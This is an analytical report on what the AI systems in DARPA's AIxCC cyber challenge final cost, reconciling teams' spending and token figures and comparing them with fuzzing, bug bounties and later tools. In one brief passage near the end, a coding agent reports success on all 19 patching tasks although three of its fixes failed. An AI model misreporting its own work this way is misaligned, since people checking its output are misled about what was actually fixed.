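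Carney also reported more model spending than the later papers but fewer queries, which is odd. If he had worked from an earlier, incomplete set of records, both numbers should have been lower. The query count may have grown as the organizers processed more logs, since Kim and colleagues published theirs almost six weeks after the ceremony. The extra spending may be charges that the organizers could not assign to a team, or that fell outside the scored round. Leaving out Fuzzing Brain's queries would give 1.91 million, and leaving out those of 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse would give 1.92 million (both derived), so the totals don't show which teams, if any, are missing from his count.

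The model gap is 4% of model spending and less than 1% of the total, too small to affect any comparison between teams.

For Lacrosse, Zhang and colleagues report $0.6K for models, $7.1K for Azure and $7.8K in total. The $0.1K gap can be explained by rounding. With the $631 model bill that Trail of Bits lists, all three figures are correctly rounded if the Azure bill was between $7,119 and $7,150 (derived). Kim and colleagues' $0.7K for models is then slightly too high, perhaps because someone subtracted $7.1K from $7.8K. Trail of Bits' table gives an incorrect total of $7.2K, which a misplaced decimal point in the model bill could explain, since $7,100 + $63.10 = $7,163.

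Two less precise statements are also easy to misread. Trail of Bits wrote that Buttercup made "over 100,000" model requests, which is true, but Kim and colleagues report 613,900. Zhang and colleagues describe the Azure clusters as having budgets of "hundreds of dollars per challenge". That description fits what teams spent on Azure, an average of $746 per project ($276,600 / (7 × 53)), but the budget was $1,604 per project ($85,000 / 53). Both per-project figures are derived.

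### How the organizers collected the logs

The systems reported their activity in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. DARPA's scoring guide required them to log their model calls, including inputs, outputs and durations, and encouraged teams to send more than the minimum. It could take up to seven days after the round closed for teams to regain access to their Azure subscriptions, partly because the organizers wanted them to rely on the logs.

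Those logs have gaps. Kim and colleagues report that unstable servers cut some of Team Atlanta's logs short, so the team could not tell which of its modules had found one of its PoVs. Because of such gaps, and because teams chose what to upload, the token counts are only a lower bound.

Logs can also make a system look more productive than it was. Team Atlanta's contain 1,003 PoVs, of which 118 passed the organizers' automatic check, and 41 patches that passed. The official results credit the team with 43 PoVs and 31 patches. Kim and colleagues explain that some submissions that passed were later found to be duplicates or failed manual review. (This also supports duplicates as the explanation for DARPA's $152 figure, since at least 75 of one team's passing PoVs earned no separate credit.)

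According to the same report, Team Atlanta correctly assessed 8 of 10 valid SARIF warnings. The organizers sent only 8 valid warnings, and the competition database lists 6 correct assessments for the team.

Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these problems to the telemetry's purpose. The organizers designed it mainly to monitor and score the systems during the round, so it was much less useful for working out afterward why a system had failed.

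### Checking the token counts against prices

The providers' list prices are an independent check on the token counts, because the organizers charged for model use at those prices. In mid-2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. The table applies the Sonnet 4 rates to every team's recorded tokens, whichever models the team used.

| Team | Recorded tokens at Claude Sonnet 4's full price (derived) | Actual model spend | Actual as a share of full price (derived) |
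|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $21.9K | $29.4K | 134% |
| Trail of Bits | $44.5K | $21.1K | 47% |
| Theori | $8.0K | $11.5K | 145% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $2.5K | $12.2K | 483% |
| Shellphish | $17.1K | $2.9K | 17% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1.4K | $1.1K | 78% |
| Lacrosse | $0.9K | $0.6K | 71% |

A figure well above 100% suggests that the team used expensive models or that some of its logs are missing. Missing logs can't explain a figure well below 100%, because including the missing calls would lower it further. Either the team paid less per token, its logs overcounted tokens, or its recorded spend was too low.

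#### Trail of Bits

At full price, Buttercup's 12.83 billion input tokens would have cost $38,490 and its 402 million output tokens $6,033, for a total of $44,523. Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup, spent $21,100.

Cheaper models explain little of this. The team spent only about $600 with OpenAI, which would have bought 1.5 billion input tokens from GPT-4.1 mini at $0.40 per million. The other 11.33 billion tokens would have cost $33,990 at Claude Sonnet 4's full price, but the team spent $20,600 with Anthropic (all derived).

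Discounts for repeated text could account for the gap. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, a provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Anthropic charged a tenth of its normal input price to read this cached text, or $0.30 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, and 25% more than the normal price to store it.

After paying for output, Trail of Bits had $21,100 − $6,033 = $15,067 left for input, or $1.17 per million tokens. If *c* is the share of input that came from the cache, then

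3 × (1 − *c*) + 0.30 × *c* = 1.17

and *c* is about 68%. If the team also paid the storage surcharge on all the rest, the share rises to about 75% (both derived). That is believable for a system that sent long requests containing much of the same source code again and again. Trail of Bits' token count and its bill are therefore consistent, provided that the logs counted cached tokens as input.

#### Shellphish

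Caching discounts cannot explain the mismatch between Shellphish's token counts and the $2,900 it reported spending on language models. At Claude Sonnet 4's prices, its 4.69 billion input tokens would have cost $14,070 without caching. Even if the input had been free, its 205 million output tokens would have cost $3,077, more than the reported total.

DARPA's top three models for the team were o4-mini and two Claude models with the same price. For the lowest possible bill with these three, suppose every input token came from the cache and the team's $400 with OpenAI went entirely to o4-mini's output, at $4.40 per million tokens. That would cover 91 million output tokens. The total would be

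$400 + (114 million × $15 per million) + (4,690 million × $0.30 per million) = $3,520 (derived).

This is still over $500 too high. Heavy use of much cheaper models could explain the difference, but those models would have to be outside DARPA's top three.

Alternatively, the logs may have counted some calls twice, which can happen when an agent and the software that sends its requests each record the same call. If every call appeared twice, the halved counts would fit the bill with about 90% of input from the cache (derived). Shellphish's telemetry award was for thorough reporting, which doesn't rule out double counting. Until someone settles this, the team's low cost per token is a poor guide to what its methods would cost others.

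#### Fuzzing Brain

Fuzzing Brain's logs record fewer tokens than its spending suggests. The team spent $3,100 with OpenAI, and GPT-4o is first on DARPA's list of the team's models. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At the team's recorded mix of input and output, $3,100 would buy about 820 million tokens, but the logs contain only 501 million for all providers combined (derived). The team may have used a more expensive OpenAI model for some calls, but missing logs are the more likely explanation.

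This also suggests that the dollar figures did not come from the same logs as the token counts. The organizers supplied the access keys, so they could have checked the providers' bills as well as the telemetry. If they did, the dollar figures are more reliable than the token counts, and costs per token or per query are the least reliable of the published ratios.

### What the scored-round figures exclude

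The $355,500 covers seven finished systems for six days. It leaves out nearly everything the teams, the organizers and others spent to make those six days possible.

| Money outside the scored round | Per team | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Azure budget for development | $100,000 | $700,000 (derived) |
| Model credit for development | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Budgets for the three exhibition rounds | $140,000 (derived) | $980,000 (derived) |
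| Award to each finalist | $2,000,000 | $14,000,000 (derived) |

The model credit came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. DARPA says each company gave each team $50,000. The table shows what teams could spend, but some did not use it all. Buttercup, for example, used very little in the first exhibition round. Other teams may have spent more than their credit. Kim and colleagues say a team could exceed it during development if it paid the difference. They don't say how much Team Atlanta paid, if anything.

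Trail of Bits says the $2 million was for a year of work on each system after the semifinal, but teams had also received money earlier. Kim and colleagues put the competition's prizes at $29.5 million in total. Subtracting the $14 million for finalists and the $8.5 million DARPA awarded in the final leaves about $7 million (derived), which included $1 million for Trail of Bits. The teams could have spent that money on their semifinal systems, parts of which may have carried over to the final.

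#### Work without a published price

Engineering labor was probably the largest cost, and the published accounts barely measure it. Trail of Bits says the seven systems took "thousands of hours" of research and engineering, which is almost certainly an underestimate. Team Atlanta's report alone has 46 authors, and one month of full-time work from each would come to about 7,400 hours, at 160 hours a month.

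Team Atlanta trained its patching model, a version of Llama, before the final, so the training did not count against its Azure budget for that round.

Five teams also started their fuzzers with inputs they had collected beforehand from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Good starting inputs save processor time because the fuzzer doesn't have to rediscover the basic structure of a file format. Whoever had fuzzed those projects earlier, in some cases over many years, paid to produce these inputs.

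The organizers also supplied the harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count 301 across the 24 scored code bases. Many already existed in OSS-Fuzz, and the organizers added projects to the service where necessary. Someone using one of these systems on a program without harnesses would have to write them or have software generate them. The five projects that tested the systems' ability to generate harnesses were unscored, so the results don't show what that would cost.

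#### Checking and disclosure

The only usable labor figure is for human checking. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test of two patching agents, manual review took one person-week per agent. At 40 hours a week, the two reviews took 80 hours for 110 patches, or about 44 minutes per patch (derived).

The reviewers' time would have cost more than the model calls for both agents at any wage above $4.27 an hour (derived, $341 / 80 hours). Their job was also easier than most maintainers' would be, because the organizers had designed and documented the flaws. The organizers also reviewed patches by hand after the final, and the teams' bills don't include that time.

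Real vulnerabilities then had to be disclosed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kudu Dynamics and two security groups, OSTIF and ADALogics, contacted each project privately, shared the inputs that caused the crashes and advised on repairs. They kept the details secret until the project released a fix or, as a rule, until 90 days had passed. This work continued long after the systems had stopped running, and its cost is not public.

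Fitting a finished system into a real project also costs money. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million in prizes for this, or $200,000 per team, which is nearly twice Team Atlanta's total bill for the scored round.

### How development money changes the cost of a patch

The next table adds the development budgets, one at a time, to the scored-round spending and divides the total by the final's results. It assumes that teams spent every dollar available to them outside the scored round.

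| Costs included | Total | Per vulnerability found by a team (203) | Per accepted patch (99) | Per distinct flaw (79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored round only | $355,500 | $1,750 | $3,590 | $4,500 |
| Plus development credit | $2,105,500 | $10,370 | $21,270 | $26,650 |
| Plus exhibition rounds | $3,085,500 | $15,200 | $31,170 | $39,060 |
| Plus finalist awards | $17,085,500 | $84,170 | $172,580 | $216,270 |

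Including development credit alone raises every cost about sixfold. Including the awards brings the cost of a patch to 48 times the scored-round figure. All these figures are derived.

The lower rows would be a fair price only if nobody ever used the systems again. A team pays for development once and can then run its system many times. If all seven systems went through *n* rounds like the final, with the same spending and results each time, the cost per accepted patch would be

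($1,750,000 / *n* + $355,500) / 99

counting only the development credit. That gives $21,270 after one round, $5,360 after 10 and $3,770 after 100. Development and running costs would be equal after about five rounds. If the exhibition budgets and awards also count as development, it would take about 47 (all derived).

In practice, development would continue after the first round, because someone would have to keep the system working as language models and build tools changed. For someone who downloads one of the finished systems, the marginal cost excludes the original development and covers only installing, running and maintaining the system and checking its output.

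### What DARPA and the researchers have released

At the ceremony, DARPA promised to release the competition's telemetry and other data within weeks. Carney's slides gave October 2025 as the target, depending on disclosure to maintainers. Some of the challenge material was public by then, since curl's maintainer examined the planted flaws in his project that month, but AIxCC's main dataset was still unavailable in March 2026.

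As of August 30, 2026, the front page of AIxCC's archive listed no spending data. The archive offered the code for all seven systems, the interface they used to submit their work, a tool for browsing the challenge code, and the scoring software. That software uses logs of competition events, so outsiders with the full logs could also check the number of successes behind DARPA's $152 figure.

Zhang and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. Their companion website has extended analysis and links to the official challenges. They deposited data, scripts, team questionnaires and meeting notes in the public research repository Zenodo, but the competition data and the software they used to analyze it were still pending DARPA's official release.

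None of these accounts breaks spending down by project or by vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed figures, dividing dollars by team and provider, and tokens by team and model.

It may still be possible to break down spending by project, at least for language models. Some of the telemetry identifies the project a model call was for, which is how Zhang and colleagues noticed Theori's system still working on old projects. Team Atlanta's spending may be even easier to break down, because the proxy that enforced its spending caps should have recorded what each module spent on each project.

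Azure costs would be harder to divide among projects, because the projects shared some machines and storage. Cost per vulnerability would be harder still to calculate, because a fuzzer can find three flaws in one run, and any split of that run's cost between them would be arbitrary.

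## What the figures can be compared with

The fairest comparison for any one finalist is with the other six, which had the same projects, deadlines and budgets.

The teams also did not get equal working time for their money, because three systems stopped scoring partway through. Zhang and colleagues add that basic techniques could solve roughly half of the planted vulnerabilities, but that the organizers released many of these from phase 3 onward. A system that had crashed by then missed easy vulnerabilities as well as hard ones.

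Teams also chose different models, and the choice can change which design looks best. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran three designs with two models on 19 Java flaws from the competition's delta scans.

| Patching design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12 | 10 |
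| One agent | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialized agents | 13 | 8 |

The design with several agents ranked first with one model and last with the other. Trail of Bits and Theori both used several agents for patching, but Trail of Bits bought mostly Claude and Theori bought mostly OpenAI's models, so any comparison of their costs is partly a comparison of those models.

Teams also differed in how many wrong patches they were willing to submit. The seven systems submitted 202 patches that counted, of which 103 were wrong, and Theori and Fuzzing Brain sent 89 of the wrong ones (derived). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these to bursts of submissions on one or two projects. Shellphish, by contrast, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, and all 11 of its patches were correct.

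Wrong patches lose a team a few points, but a maintainer would also have to spend time checking them. Manual review took 44 minutes per patch in the laboratory. At that rate, checking all of Theori's patches would take 2.3 hours for each correct one, compared with 0.9 hours for Trail of Bits (both derived). Theori's correct patches each cost about $490 less, so they would still be cheaper unless the reviewer's time cost more than about $350 an hour (derived).

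Finally, each system ran only once, so nobody knows how much a team's results would have changed in a repeat of the round. Some of the gaps between teams are small. If Theori had produced 15 accepted patches instead of 20, it would have spent $2,120 on each, and Trail of Bits would have had the lowest cost per accepted patch (derived).

Later tests suggest that repeat runs produce different results. In *PatchIsland* (2026), members of Team Atlanta ran each of their five patching agents several times on 92 planted flaws from the competition's data. They chose five runs per agent because the number of flaws fixed kept rising over the first few runs.

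A rival team took the patching components out of RoboDuck and Buttercup and ran them on the same flaws. One fixed 57 and the other 16, but the paper's text and table disagree about which was which. In the final, the two full systems had 20 and 19 patches accepted. The test is poor evidence of which patcher was better, because a competitor ran it and removing a component from its system may have broken it. It does suggest that similar results in the final could come from very different patchers.

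### Whether spending bought points

Kim and colleagues write that the spending data show "clear correlations between resource investment and performance". Zhang and colleagues claim more narrowly that the ranking by model spending closely matches the ranking by score. Rank correlation tests both claims, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Team | Rank by score | Rank by model spend | Squared difference | Rank by total spend | Squared difference |
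|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Theori | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shellphish | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lacrosse | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 30 |

For *n* teams the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

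With seven teams, the denominator is 7 × 48 = 336, which gives

- model spend and score: 1 − 12/336 = 0.96
- total spend and score: 1 − 180/336 = 0.46

(both derived).

The match between the teams' ranking by score and their ranking by spending on language models is unlikely to be luck. Only seven of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven teams match the order of the scores at least as closely. About 15% of orderings match it at least as closely as the ranking by total spending does (both figures are derived).

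The weaker correlation, between total spending and score, also depends on Team Atlanta, which came first on both measures, and Lacrosse, which came last on both. Among the other five teams, that correlation is −0.50, while the correlation between model spending and score is still 0.90 (both derived). The broad claim about resources is therefore poorly supported, and the claim about models needs an explanation.

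Part of the explanation is probably that models earned points. All seven systems used models to write patches, and patches and bundles made up 68% of the points before penalties (derived). Model spending has a rank correlation of 0.89 with accepted patches but only 0.44 with vulnerabilities found (both derived), as one would expect if ordinary fuzzing found many of the vulnerabilities and models did most of the patching.

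But finding flaws also causes spending. Atlantis, for example, requested a patch only after it had a new PoV, so a system like this spends more on model calls because it is already doing well. Outages also link low spending with low scores, because a crashed system finds no more flaws and makes no more model calls. Its rented machines may go on costing money, however, so model spending would follow the score more closely than Azure spending would.

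Outages can't fully explain the correlation between model spending and score, because Trail of Bits stopped scoring early and still came second on both. Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug kept running and ranked low on both, though each had a fault of its own. 42-b3yond-6ug's was a submission bug, and the correlation is sensitive to it. With the 209 to 272 points the team might have scored without the bug, the correlation falls to between 0.82 and 0.61 (derived).

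Seven teams are also too few to separate the effect of spending from that of system design. Team Atlanta spent the most on models, ran eight kinds of patching agent, and was among the few teams to score throughout the round. Any of these could account for its lead, and no other finalist matched it on two of them but differed on the third. The data are consistent with model spending raising scores, but they aren't enough to estimate how many points another $1,000 would have added.

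### What ordinary tools did in the laboratory

The finalists' systems can be compared with simpler tools, which might have done the same work for less money. Besides the two patching agents already mentioned, Claude Code and Team Atlanta's MultiRetrieval, Zhang and colleagues tested parallel fuzzing without language models on the 63 planted vulnerabilities. They ran each tool three times and counted a vulnerability as solved if any run solved it.

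| Tool | What it received | Vulnerabilities solved | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel fuzzing | The harness that could reach the flaw | 34 triggered | 8,906 CPU-hours |
| Claude Code | An input that triggered the flaw | 33 correctly patched | $119.53 in model calls |
| MultiRetrieval | An input that triggered the flaw | 31 correctly patched | $221.69 in model calls |

At Team Atlanta's planning price of 7 cents per core-hour, the fuzzing would have cost $623, or $18 per vulnerability triggered (both figures are derived). Theori, the finalist that spent the least per vulnerability, paid $940 for each.

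Most of that gap comes from information the researchers gave the fuzzers. In the final, a system did not know which harnesses could reach a flaw, or whether a project had any flaws. Multiplying the number of harnesses in each code base by its number of scored projects, then adding the results, gives about 780 places to search, including 329 for Wireshark. Finding the 63 vulnerabilities required searching at most 63 of these places, so the finalists had at least 12 times as many to consider as they needed (all derived).

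Fuzzing all 780 at the same average effort would take about 110,000 CPU-hours and cost $7,700, or roughly $230 for each of the 34 vulnerabilities (derived). This is still well below any finalist's figure, but it covers only finding crashes, not sorting duplicates, producing patches or keeping capacity ready for eight projects at once.

It would also yield a different set of vulnerabilities. The finalists together found 54, including 22 that the fuzzers missed. The fuzzers triggered the other 32 and only two that every finalist missed (derived).

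The patching agents had an even larger head start, because someone had already found and proved the flaw. MultiRetrieval is the closest comparison with the final, since Team Atlanta also used it there. Its model calls cost about $7 per correct patch in the laboratory, while the earlier estimate for all of Team Atlanta's patching was $540. The higher figure includes machines that cost money even when there was nothing to patch.

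The laboratory count also leaves out the patches that human reviewers rejected, which a system working alone would have submitted. The finalists had no human reviewers during the round, yet together they fixed 16 vulnerabilities that neither agent fixed.

These tests therefore give a rough minimum cost for two steps, fuzzing in the right place and writing a patch for a known crash. A team that wanted the whole service would also have to pay for the work between them.

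### Bug bounties

In its results release, DARPA compared the $152 figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies and software projects pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It said the systems could produce reports and patches "for a fraction of the cost of traditional methods", and that bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A bounty is the price of one accepted report about software in use, while DARPA's figure is an average per success. The bounty's buyer pays nothing for failed searches, because the researchers bear that cost. A flaw with a PoV, a patch and a bundle counts as three successes, so it cost three times DARPA's figure, or $456 (derived). That is already within the range DARPA gave for bounties, and at the better-supported $833 per success, the cost is about $2,500.

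The planted flaws and ready-made harnesses also made the search easier. A bounty hunter usually has to choose a target and work out how to test it, without knowing whether it has any flaws to find. Many bounty programs pay more for more dangerous flaws, while DARPA's average counts a serious memory error and a correctly dismissed false alarm equally.

The real vulnerabilities are a better basis for comparison because nobody planted them. The seven teams together spent $14,220 per real vulnerability, and Fuzzing Brain spent $12,570 for each of the six it found ($75,400 / 6, derived). Both figures are within DARPA's range for bounties and well above its lower end, although they overstate the cost of searching for real vulnerabilities alone.

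DARPA's comparison still has some merit. The teams found the real vulnerabilities during searches they were already paying for, so at no extra cost. The systems also worked to a deadline of six or 12 hours, while a project that offers a bounty has to wait until somebody chooses to look. A bounty can't ensure that someone examines every code change before release.

A finalist's report could also be more useful than an ordinary one, because a PoV counted only if it made the program crash, and 12 of the 25 real vulnerabilities came with a patch. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with reports that lack such proof or a patch. The curl project, whose code the organizers used in the final, closed its bounty program after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, criticized Google for reporting valid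 bugs without supplying patches.

For a small project, the bounty may be a minor part of what a bug report costs. DARPA's comparison leaves out maintainers' time. A fair comparison would add the time they spend on bad reports to the cost of bounties, and the time they spend checking wrong patches to the cost of the automated systems.

### Later costs

Later work suggests that running these systems can cost much less than it did in the final. Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs them on a single machine instead of the competition's cloud. They adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules and tried them on eight open-source projects. Each campaign had 16 processor cores for 24 hours and up to $50 of model calls.

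This was far less than Team Atlanta had planned for a project in the final:

| Resource per project | Team Atlanta's plan for the final | OSS-CRS limit | Ratio (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 18,000 core-hours | 384 core-hours (derived) | 47 |
| Model calls | $900 | $50 | 18 |

The modules found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. If there was one campaign per project and each used its full allowance, the cost was

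8 × ($50 + 384 × $0.07) = $615,

or about $62 per bug (derived). When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed one more, while six reports awaited a response. Counting only those four raises the cost to $154 each (derived), which is close to DARPA's $152 by coincidence.

The projects were different from those in the final, and some were new to OSS-Fuzz, so they may still have had easy bugs. Nobody planted flaws in them, so the share of flaws that the modules missed is unknown. The $615 also excludes the labor of Chin and colleagues, who needed more than eight person-days to adapt the three modules and reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to maintainers. Even so, the result suggests that a project could get useful findings on a smaller budget than those in the final.

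They also warn, citing Theori's released code, that a single system without limits can spend more than $1,000 an hour on model calls. Theori's average in the final, including machines, was $223 an hour over the whole round (derived).

OpenSSF took over OSS-CRS in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). It now also has a larger benchmark, with 304 planted flaws. According to OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, the evaluation cost $31,000 in total and used 245,000 CPU-hours, with model calls limited to $30 per trial.

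That works out to $102 per planted flaw in the benchmark, compared with $5,640 in the final ($355,500 / 63, both derived). Neither figure is a cost per flaw found. It is also unclear whether the $31,000 covers both machines and models or only models. At 7 cents per core-hour, the computing alone would cost $17,150 (derived), so the total is large enough to cover both.

The results are better evidence of how the tools have changed. Ordinary fuzzing found 80 of the 304 flaws. Claude Code, with only basic instructions, found 74 of those 80 as well as others. In the 2025 laboratory test, it only had to repair flaws that someone else had already found.

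Patching has improved too. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta members at Georgia Tech, tested 10 combinations of coding tool and model on the same 63 planted flaws, with a triggering input and a crash log for each flaw. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in 2025. The real improvement may be larger, since each combination ran once, while the 2025 result combined three runs.

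Team Atlanta did not publish what these patches cost. According to the post, even with the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong, so they still needed checking. The researchers then had another model choose among patches from several agents. Three candidates were generally enough, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the choice.

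Newer models do not necessarily make a correct patch cheaper. Anthropic's list price for its Opus models fell by two-thirds between Opus 4, which some finalists used, and Opus 4.5, which Team Atlanta tested in 2026. But a newer tool may use more tokens. Xu and colleagues found that Claude Code fixed 16 of the 19 Java flaws they tested, more than any specialized design, but at a much higher token cost. It also reported success on all 19, so finding the three failures required running the tests.

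Other claims about later costs are harder to use. According to daily.dev, FuzzingBrain has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, but without the amount spent, the cost per vulnerability can't be calculated. Cybersecurity Dive described the finalists' open-source tools as much cheaper to run than Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, but this compares complete systems with a model. The finalists' tools are free to download, but they still need machines and model calls, and their running cost depends heavily on which model the user connects.
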